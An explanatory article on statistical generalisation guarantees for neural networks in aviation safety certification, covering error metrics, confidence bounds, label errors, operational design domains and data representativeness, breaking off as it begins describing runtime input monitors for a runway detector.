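# Generalisation guarantees that bound a learned model's average error, and their limits in safety certification

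## Background: how a learned model's errors are measured and why certifiers want a bound

A generalisation guarantee sets an upper limit on a trained model's average error in service, on inputs that played no part in its development. The limit is the average error that engineers measured on the data they had, plus an allowance for the data they did not have. Because the measurement rests on a random sample, the limit holds only with a stated probability. These guarantees come from statistical learning theory, the branch of statistics that studies learning from examples. Since 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have studied them with industry as one way to show that a neural network is fit for use in an aircraft.

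### Fitting a model to examples

Some tasks have a correct answer for every input, but programmers can't write rules that find it reliably enough. For example, the runway has a definite position in a photograph taken from an approaching aircraft, but hand-written rules for finding it in the pixels are far less accurate than a landing system needs. The true function, f, pairs each input x with its correct answer f(x). Supervised learning uses examples with recorded answers to build a learned model, f̂ (read "f-hat"), that approximates f. The recorded answers are usually slightly off because of small labelling and sensor errors. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, ask that these errors be as small as possible and average out to zero.

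In a neural network, f̂ is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, usually millions of them. Training software computes the network's outputs for the examples, scores them against the correct answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the score, repeating these steps many times. The scoring rule is the metric, m. A common choice for numerical outputs is the squared error, (f̂(x) − f(x))². The weights stay fixed after training, and the aviation work on guarantees covers only such frozen models. A system that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the model that was tested.

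A low score on the training examples proves little. A network with enough weights can reproduce every training answer and still be badly wrong on everything in between, which is overfitting. Engineers therefore split their data into three sets:

- The training set fixes the weights.
- The validation set lets engineers compare candidate models and settings, such as the number of layers, and choose one.
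- The test set gives a score for the chosen model on examples that influenced neither the weights nor the choice.

The average of the metric over any one of these sets is a development error, E_in. Engineers and certifiers want to know the expected error, E_out, which is the average over all the inputs the model could receive in service, but nobody can observe it. Training error tends to understate E_out the most. Validation error is a fair estimate at first but becomes less reliable with use. If engineers try enough models against the same validation set, they end up selecting one that happens to suit that set, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the validation set can itself become a training set.

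The test set is useful only if it is kept from the developers. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose giving it to a separate quality or certification team and keeping version records to show that no test example was used in development. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, correct a "somewhat misleading" passage in their project's first report and state that the cycle of training and validation must not involve the test set. They do allow engineers to score several models on it under careful control, since uncontrolled reuse would invalidate the guarantee.

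### An invented example: offset from the centreline

In this example, whose system and figures are invented, a network takes one image from a camera on a landing aircraft and returns the aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline in metres. Both the true offset and the network's output always lie within ±2.5 m, so no error can exceed 5 m, or 25 m² when squared. The test set holds 10,000 images, each from a different, independent approach. The mean squared error over those images is 0.25 m², which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.5 m. The engineers accept a probability δ of 0.001 that their sample was so unrepresentative that the bound they compute from it is false.

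In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft towards the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three networks, each of which estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. The network they examined is tiny by current standards, with four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units before the output. Its images came from a flight simulator, with 179,327 used for training and 26,396 for testing.

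### Distribution, expectation, variance and independence

The operating distribution, X, describes how often each kind of input occurs in service, such as the share of landings that happen at night, under cloud or on worn paint. An expected error is defined only once someone has specified X. For the simulator-trained network, Paul and colleagues report a combined squared-error score for its two outputs of 3.7 on afternoon images, 3.2 in the morning, 2.7 under overcast and 15.7 at night. If the four conditions are equally common, the average is about 6.4. If only one landing in ten happens at night and the other conditions share the rest equally, the same network's average is about 4.5.

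The expectation, or long-run average, is the value the mean would approach as more and more landings were drawn from the operating distribution. The 0.25 m² in the invented example is an estimate of this value from 10,000 draws.

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its expectation. Two very different networks could both have produced that mean squared error of 0.25 m². One might miss by exactly half a metre on every image, so its squared errors would have zero variance. Another might be perfect on 9,900 images and miss by 5 m on the remaining 100, which gives the same mean (100 × 25 ÷ 10,000) but a variance of about 6.2 m⁴. If those figures also hold in service, the first network would average 0.25 m² again on a fresh test set, while the second network's mean over 10,000 fresh images would typically differ from the true average by about 0.025 m². A sample mean is therefore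 less reliable when the variance is higher. The second network is also much more alarming in a landing aid, because it sometimes misses by 5 m.

Two images are independent, for this purpose, if knowing the error on one gives no information about the error on the other. Successive frames from one landing are far from independent, because they share the same light and runway and show nearly the same view. Ten thousand frames from ten landings therefore contain far less information than one frame from each of ten thousand landings, which is the reason for the sampling rule in the example. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA study (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), makes it a key requirement that test data be independent of the training data and follow the same distribution. Otherwise, the test score is a poor estimate of performance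 in service.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Safety engineers begin with failure conditions, which are states that harm or endanger the aircraft or the people in it and are caused by one or more failures. They rank each condition by severity, and the more severe the condition, the rarer it must be. The scale below comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners.

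| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
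| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure means one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it comes from a target of less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps a hundred failure conditions that could kill people, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

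The FAA treats the number as a guideline that provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and it separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. Probability calculations also handle some faults poorly, such as mistakes in software. Engineers can estimate the rate at which a pump wears out, but a software mistake is present from the first day and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. For complex systems, regulators therefore also look for development assurance, which means disciplined specification, review and testing. The rigour increases with the severity of the consequences, from Level D for minor failure conditions to Level A for catastrophic ones.

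The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which relies heavily on tracing. According to Durand and colleagues, each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. Tracing must also work in reverse, so that the aircraft carries no code without a purpose.

### Why tracing fails for learned weights

There is no good way to say which requirement a single weight in the centreline network, say 0.0213, implements. Durand and colleagues give several reasons. A network may have millions of weights, and different inputs use different subsets of them, so no one can isolate the effect of a single weight on the output. The weight also came from the training data, so any trace would have to run through that data, whereas an engineer would derive a value in a conventional flight controller from physics or from a requirement.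 Finally, the intermediate layers build representations of the image that people cannot interpret.

Agogino and colleagues at NASA make a slightly narrower claim, that engineers cannot readily establish the usual traceability for certain kinds of function, such as the perception a camera-based landing aid relies on. In 2026, Paul and colleagues still could not count on tracing parts of a network to requirements. They ask engineers to list the ways the network's behaviour could contribute to harm, and to cover each one with a requirement on either the network component or the equipment that receives its output.

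Durand and colleagues reviewed the available methods for proving a network correct and found them limited. Formal verifiers can prove that no small disturbance of a given input will upset the output, but the ones they review are slow, limited to small networks, or dependent on details of the network's design. Methods for explaining a network's behaviour help with debugging but don't provide the interpretability that certifiers expect of software. They propose instead to treat the network as a black box and judge it on measured performance, much as engineers qualify a piece of hardware.

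If performance on a sample is to replace inspection of the code, certifiers need a bound on how far the expected error could exceed the error on that sample. A generalisation guarantee provides this by adding a generalisation term, ε, to the development error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, the expected error is no more than the sum of the two. For the centreline network with δ = 0.001, the average squared error in service would be at most 0.25 m² plus ε, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unlucky sample has made this bound false. The guarantee's usefulness depends on the size of ε and on whether the safety case needs a bound on average error.

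### The EASA, FAA and Daedalean projects

The approach entered aviation certification largely through joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software based on neural networks. EASA and Daedalean ran the first project from July 2019 to March 2020 and published *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, which uses Daedalean's visual landing system as its worked example. The project developed learning assurance, EASA's name for the activities meant to show that a model's training and testing justify trust in it. It arranged these activities in a W-shaped sequence that extends the V-shaped one used in aerospace engineering. In November 2020, EASA (2020) called the generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of learning assurance. A second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, covered running trained models on aircraft hardware, explaining their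 outputs and assessing system safety. Cima and colleagues' version of its report is a 2024 reissue with an added appendix on graphics processors. The FAA ran its own project with Daedalean from September 2020 to September 2021, including flight tests in Florida. The report is dated 27 November 2021, but the FAA put it online only on 23 May 2022, according to a Daedalean press release carried by AVweb (2022). Daedalean's engineers were assessing their own company's product, and the FAA printed a notice that the findings are not its policy.

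None of this work closes the gap between the average error that a bound limits and the failure probability that regulators limit. Regulators state their limits per flight hour, while the bound for the centreline network is in square metres. Agogino and colleagues concede that model performance metrics "do not readily relate to safety objectives", and Paul and colleagues list the failure probability of a learned model among their open questions. The gap is narrower where other equipment checks the network's output. In an illustrative hazard analysis, Durand and colleagues class a missed runway detection as major and allow it a probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 approaches would contain one such failure on average. At 10⁻⁹ per approach, even a test set of 10 million approaches would almost certainly contain none.

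## Writing the guarantee and choosing its metrics

Cima and colleagues write the guarantee in a single line:

E_{x∼X}[m(f(x), f̂(x))] < E_in(f̂, D, m) + ε, for every m in M

The left-hand side is the expected error, E_out, written out in full. Engineers can work out the right-hand side before the aircraft enters service. For the centreline network, the symbols have these meanings:

- f(x) is the aircraft's true offset in image x, and f̂(x) is the network's output for that image.
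- m is the metric. Cima and colleagues assume that lower is better, so engineers must first convert a score that rises with quality. The share of correct answers, for example, becomes the share of wrong ones.
- E with the subscript x∼X is the average over images from the operating distribution X.
- D is the data set that gives the development error, in this case the 10,000 test images.
- ε is the generalisation term, which shrinks towards zero as D grows.
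- M is a set of metrics, and the inequality must hold for each metric in it.

With squared error as the metric, the line becomes E_out < 0.25 m² + ε. Using one ε for every metric in M is a simplification. In practice each metric needs its own ε, because ε has the same units as the metric, such as square metres for squared error and metres for absolute error.

### What the short form leaves out

That line contains no probability. A fuller version comes from the Daedalean and FAA project, in the runway-landing report by Balduzzi and colleagues:

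P_{D_train∼Xⁿ}(E_out(f̂, m) − E_in(f̂, m, D_train) < ε) > 1 − δ

Xⁿ stands for n independent draws from X, and P is the probability over those draws. The formula describes a procedure in which engineers collect n examples, train and score a model on them, and add ε to the score. This procedure gives a true bound for more than a fraction 1 − δ of the data sets they might have collected.

The formula involves two kinds of chance. Engineers draw the data set once, during development, and δ refers to the randomness in that draw. Each landing then supplies a new image, and E_out is the average error over those images.

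The short form omits δ, n and the condition that the examples are independent draws from X, so a reader could take it for a certainty. Clavière, in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, notes that generalisation bounds typically come from statistical methods and carry a confidence level. He presents work at Collins Aerospace on a formal method meant to give a mathematical guarantee instead. The short form would be complete only for a bound of that kind.

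Leaving out δ also makes ε hard for a certifier to interpret, because the two trade off against each other. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write ε as a function of the model's complexity, the number of examples and δ. With the same 10,000 images, engineers who accept a δ of 0.1 can quote a smaller ε than engineers who insist on 0.001.

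When a guarantee is calculated from training data, as in the formula above, ε must take the model's complexity into account to allow for overfitting. The centreline guarantee uses a separate test set of 10,000 images, so its ε need not depend on the network's complexity. Its δ of 0.001 is a probability over the random draw of those images.

### Common misreadings

A δ of 0.001 does not mean that the network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad output at the next landing. Engineers could issue the same guarantee, with the same δ, for the previous section's network, which misses by 5 m on one image in 100, about ten times δ. Engineers could also cut δ to one in a million by accepting a larger ε, but the network would miss just as often.

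Strictly, δ limits the share of bounds that would be false if the sampling and calculation were repeated many times. It is not the probability that a bound already computed is false. Cima and colleagues make the same point about confidence intervals. The true value is fixed, so a given interval either contains it or does not, and the confidence level is the share of intervals that would contain it over many repetitions. If a thousand teams each collected 10,000 images and computed a bound with δ = 0.001, on average no more than one team would get a false bound. A false bound would stay false as long as the network and its operating conditions stayed the same.

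The formula puts a known upper limit on the average error, but it does not support Cima and colleagues' claim that the errors "are minimal on average". If true offsets are spread evenly between −2.5 m and 2.5 m, a network that ignores the image and always returns zero has a mean squared error of about 2.08 m². The guarantee E_out < 2.08 m² + ε would be valid for this network, even though the network is useless.

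To show that an error was minimal, engineers would need to compare the network with every possible alternative. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) separate three reasons why a model falls short of the true function, f. Even the best function that the chosen design can express may differ from f. A limited training set may favour a different function from that best one. The training software may stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it. A test score combines these shortfalls, and the guarantee limits their total without showing that any of them is as small as it could be.

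As the amount of test data grows, ε tends to zero and the bound approaches the network's expected error, but the error itself does not fall. If that error is 0.25 m², ten million test images will give a bound very close to 0.25 m².

### What each metric measures

The table shows four metrics for three invented sets of errors on the 10,000 test images. Offsets to the right of the centreline are positive, and the signed error is the true offset minus the output.

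| Errors on the test images | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error | Share of errors above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output 0.5 m too far left | 0.25 m² | 0.5 m | +0.5 m | 0% |
| Half the outputs 0.5 m too far left, half 0.5 m too far right | 0.25 m² | 0.5 m | 0 m | 0% |
| 9,900 outputs exact, 50 outputs 5 m too far left, 50 outputs 5 m too far right | 0.25 m² | 0.05 m | 0 m | 1% |

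Every row has the same mean squared error. Squaring weights large errors heavily, so one 5 m miss counts as much as a hundred 0.5 m misses. The square root of the mean squared error, 0.5 m, is in metres but need not be a typical error, since 99% of the outputs in the bottom row are exact. Squaring also discards the direction of each error, though the mean squared error can still reveal something about bias, as a later section explains.

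The mean absolute error is the average distance between output and truth. It is easier to interpret, but a 5 m miss counts only as much as ten half-metre misses, so rare large errors hardly affect it. It never exceeds the root-mean-square error, so a bound of 0.25 m² + ε on the mean squared error also limits the mean absolute error to √(0.25 + ε) m, without needing further data.

The signed error keeps the direction of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean. It doesn't satisfy "lower is better", because a mean of −2 m is lower than zero and much worse. Engineers need a limit on each side, which they can get by adding the same metric with its sign reversed or by using a two-sided bound. The Daedalean and FAA team used two-sided bounds for the six geometric quantities that their network estimates from a runway image. One is the horizontal position of the vanishing point,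 where the runway's edges would meet if extended. Its mean signed error on the validation images was 0.284, in units of the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. For illustration, the team assumed that a test set of a million images would have given the same averages, which put the expected value between 0.255 and 0.313. Both limits are above zero, so under that assumption the network's errors are systematically biased in one direction.

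A signed error needs a stated sign convention. The same report defines the error as truth minus prediction in one passage and as prediction minus truth a few pages later, so a reader could mistake an error to the left for an error to the right.

An indicator metric scores 1 if the size of the error is above a stated limit and 0 otherwise. Its development error is the share of test images with errors above the limit, and its expected error is the exceedance rate, the probability that a new image from X produces an error above the limit. Of the four metrics, this one is closest to how regulators express safety targets. However, it doesn't measure how far an error is from the limit. With a limit of 1 m, errors of 1.01 m and 5 m both score 1, while an error of 0.99 m scores 0.

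The indicator is also unsuitable for training, because a slight change to the weights usually leaves every score unchanged, so the software can't use the scores to work out how to adjust the weights. The Daedalean and FAA team trained their network on a smooth substitute, called a loss function, and tracked the performance metrics separately. A guarantee on the loss would be of little use to a safety engineer unless it also implied a limit on one of those metrics.

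The choice of metric should follow from the aircraft's requirements. The Daedalean and FAA team recommend setting metrics and target values before training, deriving them from the whole system's requirements, and keeping evidence that neither changed between experiments. Paul and colleagues describe a runway alignment system whose network must compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's, but its requirements do not yet set a numerical limit on the error and do not mention the sideways offset.

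Their combined test score is also ambiguous. If the outputs are in metres and degrees, the afternoon score of 3.7 could mean a root-mean-square offset error of 1.9 m with perfect headings, or a heading error of 1.9° with perfect offsets. A bound on the sum would not separate the two cases, so each output needs its own metric.

### Scores that are not averages over single inputs

The guarantee works only for metrics that can score each input separately, which excludes medians and percentiles. The Daedalean and FAA team tracked both, and labelled the 95th percentile "worst case" although one error in twenty is larger. On runways that were absent from the training data, the median error in the vanishing point's horizontal position was 2.9 pixels and the 95th percentile was 130.2 pixels. Engineers can get a similar measure by choosing a limit in advance, say 130 pixels, and bounding how often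 errors exceed it. They can't take the limit from the test data and then treat it as chosen in advance.

Mean average precision, a common score for object detectors, raises a harder problem. The detector Cima and colleagues study, for example, draws boxes around aircraft and gives each one a confidence. To score it, engineers pool the boxes from the whole test set and rank them by confidence. As they move down the ranking, they track precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is its average over object types.

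A confident false detection in one image lowers the precision for every box ranked below it, including boxes in other images, so no image has a fixed score of its own. Even without ranking, precision averaged over images can differ from precision pooled over all boxes. Suppose one image has a single box, which is correct, and another has nine boxes, one of them correct. The average of the two images' precisions is about 0.56, but the pooled precision is 2 out of 10, or 0.2.

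Engineers can fix a confidence threshold in advance and bound quantities averaged over images, such as the numbers of false boxes and missed aircraft per image. A guarantee on mean average precision would need a different theorem.

### Errors in the reference labels

The Daedalean and FAA team measure the two errors in the guarantee against slightly different references. They define E_out against the true function f, but calculate E_in against the recorded labels, which are imperfect. A theorem about random samples relates the error on the test images to the error on all images labelled in the same way, but relating that error to the error against f needs a separate argument.

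Random label errors usually make the guarantee pessimistic. Suppose the errors in the centreline labels average zero, have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and are unrelated to the network's errors. They then add 0.1² = 0.01 m² to the expected mean squared error, so a measured value of 0.25 m² corresponds to about 0.24 m² against the true centreline. This reasoning holds for a test set but not for training data, where the network may have learned the label errors.

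A consistent label error is more dangerous. If a surveying mistake shifts every label 0.3 m to the right, the network learns the shift, and the test does not detect it because the test labels are shifted too. The mean squared error against the labels could still be 0.25 m², but if those errors average zero, the mean squared error against the true values is 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34 m². A larger test set would not reveal the difference. The Daedalean and FAA team warns that systematic label errors might train networks "to replicate them" and that the evaluation metrics might not identify them.

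If engineers know only the size of the label errors, they can still obtain a cautious limit. The root-mean-square error against the truth is at most the root-mean-square error against the labels plus that of the labels, which here is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 m. For an indicator metric, they can lower the threshold. If no label is wrong by more than 0.1 m, every true error above 1 m will be above 0.9 m when measured against the labels, so they should count errors above 0.9 m.

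Occasional large labelling errors matter most when the exceedance rate is low. If one label in a thousand is badly wrong, 10,000 images will contain about ten false alarms, which would far outnumber a single genuine failure. When the Daedalean and FAA team examined their network's largest errors, they found a case in which the label, not the network, was wrong.

The researchers' precautions against labelling errors were largely organisational. People labelled more than 200,000 real images by hand at roughly 20 seconds each, or about 1,100 hours in total. A separate development team inspected a random sample from each batch and could accept or reject the batch but not correct it. The researchers also recommend comparing labels with independent sources such as satellite navigation tracks, which could reveal a shift shared by all human labellers. Computer-generated images have exact labels,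 but they do not strictly come from the operating distribution.

### Making the bound hold for several metrics at once

"For every m in M" can mean that each bound is reliable on its own or that all of them are true together. A safety case that relies on several bounds needs the second, which is harder to achieve. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. If engineers bound four metrics for the centreline network, each with δ = 0.001, the probability that at least one bound is false could therefore be as high as 0.004. To keep the total at 0.001, they can give each metric a δ of 0.00025. Under a standard formula for metrics with a limited range, this makes each ε about 10% larger.

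The Daedalean and FAA team bounded both the signed error and its square for six outputs, giving twelve bounds. They allowed each bound a failure probability δ of 10⁻⁷ ÷ 12, so that all twelve would hold at once with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁷. A system with three cameras, two outputs per camera and four metrics per output would need 24 bounds. Splitting a total allowed failure probability of 0.001 equally among them would give each a δ of about 0.00004.

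The union bound is often pessimistic, because metrics computed on the same images tend to be inaccurate at the same time. A sample with too few difficult images will probably understate both the squared error and the absolute error. Some bounds also need no δ of their own. For example, the squared-error bound implies a limit on the mean absolute error, which holds whenever the squared-error bound does.

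The count must include every metric the engineers chose from. If they calculate twenty metrics on the test set and report the best four, they must divide δ by twenty. Adding up probabilities fails if M contains an exceedance rate for every possible limit, because there are infinitely many limits. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, covers all the limits at once with a single δ.

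## Collecting data that match the operating conditions

A generalisation guarantee covers only the distribution the data came from. If all 10,000 test images for the centreline network came from sunny afternoons, the bound of 0.25 m² + ε would hold for landings in those conditions but would not limit the error at night. Engineers therefore have to write down the operating distribution X before they collect images, then check both the images and later landings against it.

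### Writing down the operating distribution

The written description is called the operational design domain, or ODD. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA defines it as the operating conditions in which a learned component is designed to work, expressed as a set of parameters with a range and a distribution. An ODD for the centreline network might contain these invented entries:

| Parameter | Range | Expected frequency |
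|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Day or night | 90% day, 10% night |
| Runway surface | Dry or wet | 80% dry, 20% wet |
| Runway | 40 named runways | In proportion to planned landings |
| True offset | −2.5 m to 2.5 m | As in recorded landings |
| Image brightness | 20 to 220 on a scale of 0 to 255 | As in recorded landings, separately for day and night |

The last row is split by time of day because parameters can depend on one another, and EASA expects the ODD to account for these dependencies.

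Carmakers use "ODD" for the conditions in which a whole vehicle is meant to work. EASA calls this system-level description the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the learned component, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the aircraft may land in heavier rain than the network can handle. The component's ODD can also include conditions that a description of the aircraft would omit, such as camera blur caused by vibration. EASA sets objectives for these descriptions but gives little guidance on writing them, so Werner and colleagues propose a table format and a sequence of steps.

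An operational design domain (ODD) that gives only ranges does not define an expected error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses such an ODD for a network that finds runways in images. The aircraft must be in clear daylight, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4° of its centreline, with further limits on its descent path and attitude. Checking the training data against these ranges still revealed a problem, because only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public collection of runway images, met the position and attitude limits.

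Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that engineers first look for the frequencies in records of real operations. If there are none, they use representative simulations, then a physical argument, and finally expert judgement or existing standards. If all of these fail, they flag the parameter as undefined.

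Some parameters describe the image rather than the scene. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness (the average intensity), contrast (the standard deviation of the grey levels) and entropy (roughly, how varied the grey levels are). They also warn against relying on software to correct the brightness. Software can give a dark image the right average brightness, but the image may still lack detail that a well-lit one would contain.

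### Comparing images through a few features

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, far too many for engineers to compare distributions of images directly. Cima and colleagues instead use a projection, π, which reduces each image to a few features such as time of day and brightness. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that the images in a data set D are independent draws from X.
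2. Apply π to every image. The resulting features, π(D), are then independent draws from the distribution of features that X produces. If 10% of landings happen at night, for example, about 10% of the images should show night landings.
3. It follows that if the features do not have the right distribution, the images do not have it either.
4. The reverse does not follow, because very different images can have the same features.

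As an extreme example, scrambling the pixels of every test image would leave the brightness, contrast and grey-level entropy unchanged but turn the images into meaningless noise. More realistically, all the night images might come from one unusually well-lit airport.

In the third step, engineers have only a finite sample, so a statistical test can give evidence of a mismatch but not proof, and there is some chance of a false alarm.

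Checking parameters one at a time can also miss absent combinations. If wet runways are equally common by day and by night, 2% of the centreline network's landings are on wet runways at night, or about 200 in 10,000. A test set with exactly 10% night images and 20% wet images could pass both checks without including any images of wet runways at night. Stefani and colleagues check each parameter separately and leave combinations to a companion method.

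Engineers can also have software learn the features. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The reconstruction error gives some idea of how much the list leaves out. But Cima and colleagues note that it can be hard to say what distribution the numbers should have. An airline can say how often it lands at night, but no requirement specifies how often the fourth number in the list should exceed 0.7.

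### Measuring the match

EASA asks for data that are complete, covering the whole operational design domain (ODD), and representative, with each condition appearing as often as it does in operation. EASA's guidance describes representative data as sampled "uniformly", which here means according to the operating distribution, not in equal numbers from each condition.

One way to check completeness is to divide every parameter's range into intervals and count the examples in each combination of intervals. This quickly becomes impractical. Ten intervals for each of the six position and attitude parameters in the runway-detection ODD would give a million combinations, a hundred times the number of images in the centreline test set.

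EASA suggests the chi-squared test, among other methods, for checking that data are representative. Engineers sort the examples into bins and calculate χ², the sum over all bins of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count. They reject the match if χ² is larger than chance would normally produce. The result depends heavily on the size of the data set. Suppose 10.6% of the centreline images show night landings instead of the expected 10%. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.4 and the data pass. With 10,000 images, χ² is 4.0, just above the usual limit of 3.84, and the data fail even though the proportions are the same.

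Stefani and colleagues ran into this problem with 1.97 million rows of data from simulated encounters between aircraft. The test rejected even the time remaining until closest approach, whose distribution was almost exactly the flat one they intended. They replaced the test with two measures that do not automatically grow with the sample:

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum over all bins of P × log(P ÷ Q), where P is the intended share of the data in a bin and Q is the observed share.
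- Cramér's V is √(χ² ÷ n), where n is the number of examples. It is 0.02 for the night images above, whichever sample size is used.

The altitude difference between the two aircraft shows why coverage is not enough. The data filled about 90% of the bins, but the divergence was 1.04, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the intended distribution spread out to about 2,800 feet on either side. The researchers concede that the mismatch was partly due to the intended distribution, which they had assumed, since real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences.

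The reported values of V look unreliable. By the paper's own formula, the reported V of 0.0013 for the time until closest approach would make χ² at most about 3, even with all 1.97 million rows included, and the data would have passed the test that they reportedly failed. The limits for both measures are rules of thumb, not regulatory values.

*Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the MLEAP Consortium's two-year research project for EASA, describes an earlier, broader search for ways to measure the completeness and representativeness of data. The researchers drew on more than 80 references and tested methods on air traffic control speech, photographs of aircraft damage and collision-avoidance data. Most of the methods were not designed for this purpose, none was sufficient alone, and all needed expert interpretation. The tests on speech gave no helpful results.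 The consortium recommends using the ODD to plan data collection and then using the trained model's behaviour to find weaknesses in the data.

### Counting approaches instead of frames

Data with the right frequencies can still contain too few independent examples. Suppose engineers film ten approaches and keep 1,000 frames from each. If the squared errors on any two frames from the same approach have correlation ρ, the average over all the frames is about as reliable as an average over this many independent images:

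n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, 10,000, and m is the number per approach, 1,000. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, the frames provide as much information as about 20 independent images, and with a correlation of 0.1, about 99. A faster camera would hardly help, because this equivalent number can never exceed the number of approaches divided by ρ.

Engineers rarely know ρ, so counting approaches is safer. They can pick one frame at random from each approach, or average the squared error over each approach and treat the result as a single score. Either way, the sample size is ten. Both methods weight all approaches equally, however long they last, so engineers should state that the guarantee's average is over approaches.

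Approaches can also be related, for example because they share a runway. Dario and colleagues put all images of a runway into either the training set or the validation set, because images of the same runway were too similar to split at random. Their 1,458 validation images show only five runways, so for a claim about runways not used in training, the sample size is closer to five than to 1,458. The centreline network serves a fixed list of 40 runways, so its engineers can use the number of approaches as the sample size, provided they sample each runway in proportion to its use.

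For safety-related systems, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is a weak condition for video, because neighbouring frames count as different data points. In EASA's landing example, the data split takes account of runways and landings.

The rows in Stefani and colleagues' encounter data are also not independent, because each simulated encounter supplies many of them. The chi-squared test assumes independent examples, so its result would have been doubtful even with a smaller data set. Correlation between frames also matters when a filter combines the network's outputs over time, which a later section covers.

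### Oversampling rare conditions

A test set that matches how often each condition occurs in service contains few examples of rare conditions. Engineers who want to know more about night landings might collect 5,000 day images and 5,000 night images, instead of the roughly 9,000 and 1,000 that would match service. EASA lists this method, stratified sampling, among its options. To estimate the average error in service, engineers must then weight each image by the share of its condition in service divided by that condition's share in the test set.

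| Condition | Share in service | Share in test set | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.15 m² |
| Night | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.15 m² |

The plain average over the test set is 0.65 m², which is far too high for this mix of landings. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.15 = 0.25 m², the same as for the original test set.

Oversampling gives a much better estimate of the night error but can loosen the overall bound. A single day image can now contribute up to 1.8 × 25 = 45 m² to the weighted average. Under a standard formula based on the range of the scores, ε would be about 28% larger than with 10,000 images drawn at service frequencies.

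The weights are accurate only if the service shares used to set them are accurate. If 20% of landings actually happen at night, the expected error is 0.35 m², not 0.25 m². Each extra percentage point of night landings adds 0.01 m². For this guarantee, this rate is more informative than a divergence score because it gives the effect of a mismatch in the units of the bound.

Weights also cannot make up for a condition with no examples, or for unrealistic synthetic images, such as night images that do not resemble real night landings. EASA allows synthetic data to complement real test data where appropriate, such as at the limits of the flight envelope.

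Cima and colleagues require that the training, validation and test sets all come from X. But a bound calculated from a separate test set holds even if only that set comes from X. Engineers can therefore train the centreline network on as many night images as they like without weakening its guarantee.

### Changes in service

Conditions may change after the system enters service. If an airline moves flights to the evening and the share of night landings rises from 10% to 30%, the centreline network's mean squared error will rise from 0.25 m² to 0.45 m². Checking images individually would not reveal this change, because each image is of a familiar kind. Engineers have to record conditions over many landings and compare their frequencies with those in the ODD.

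Other changes produce unfamiliar images. Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in appearance, such as different lighting or a degraded sensor, from changes in content, such as a new kind of object. EASA calls an image an outlier if it falls outside the range of any ODD parameter, and a simple range check can find it. A novelty is harder to detect because it falls within every listed range but differs in some way the ODD should have covered, such as a line of ploughed snow that looks like a runway marking.

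### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor is software that checks inputs or outputs during operation and rejects those that seem unsafe. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on their runway detector. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second measured the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edge detail in each image, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third checked for unusual values inside the network.

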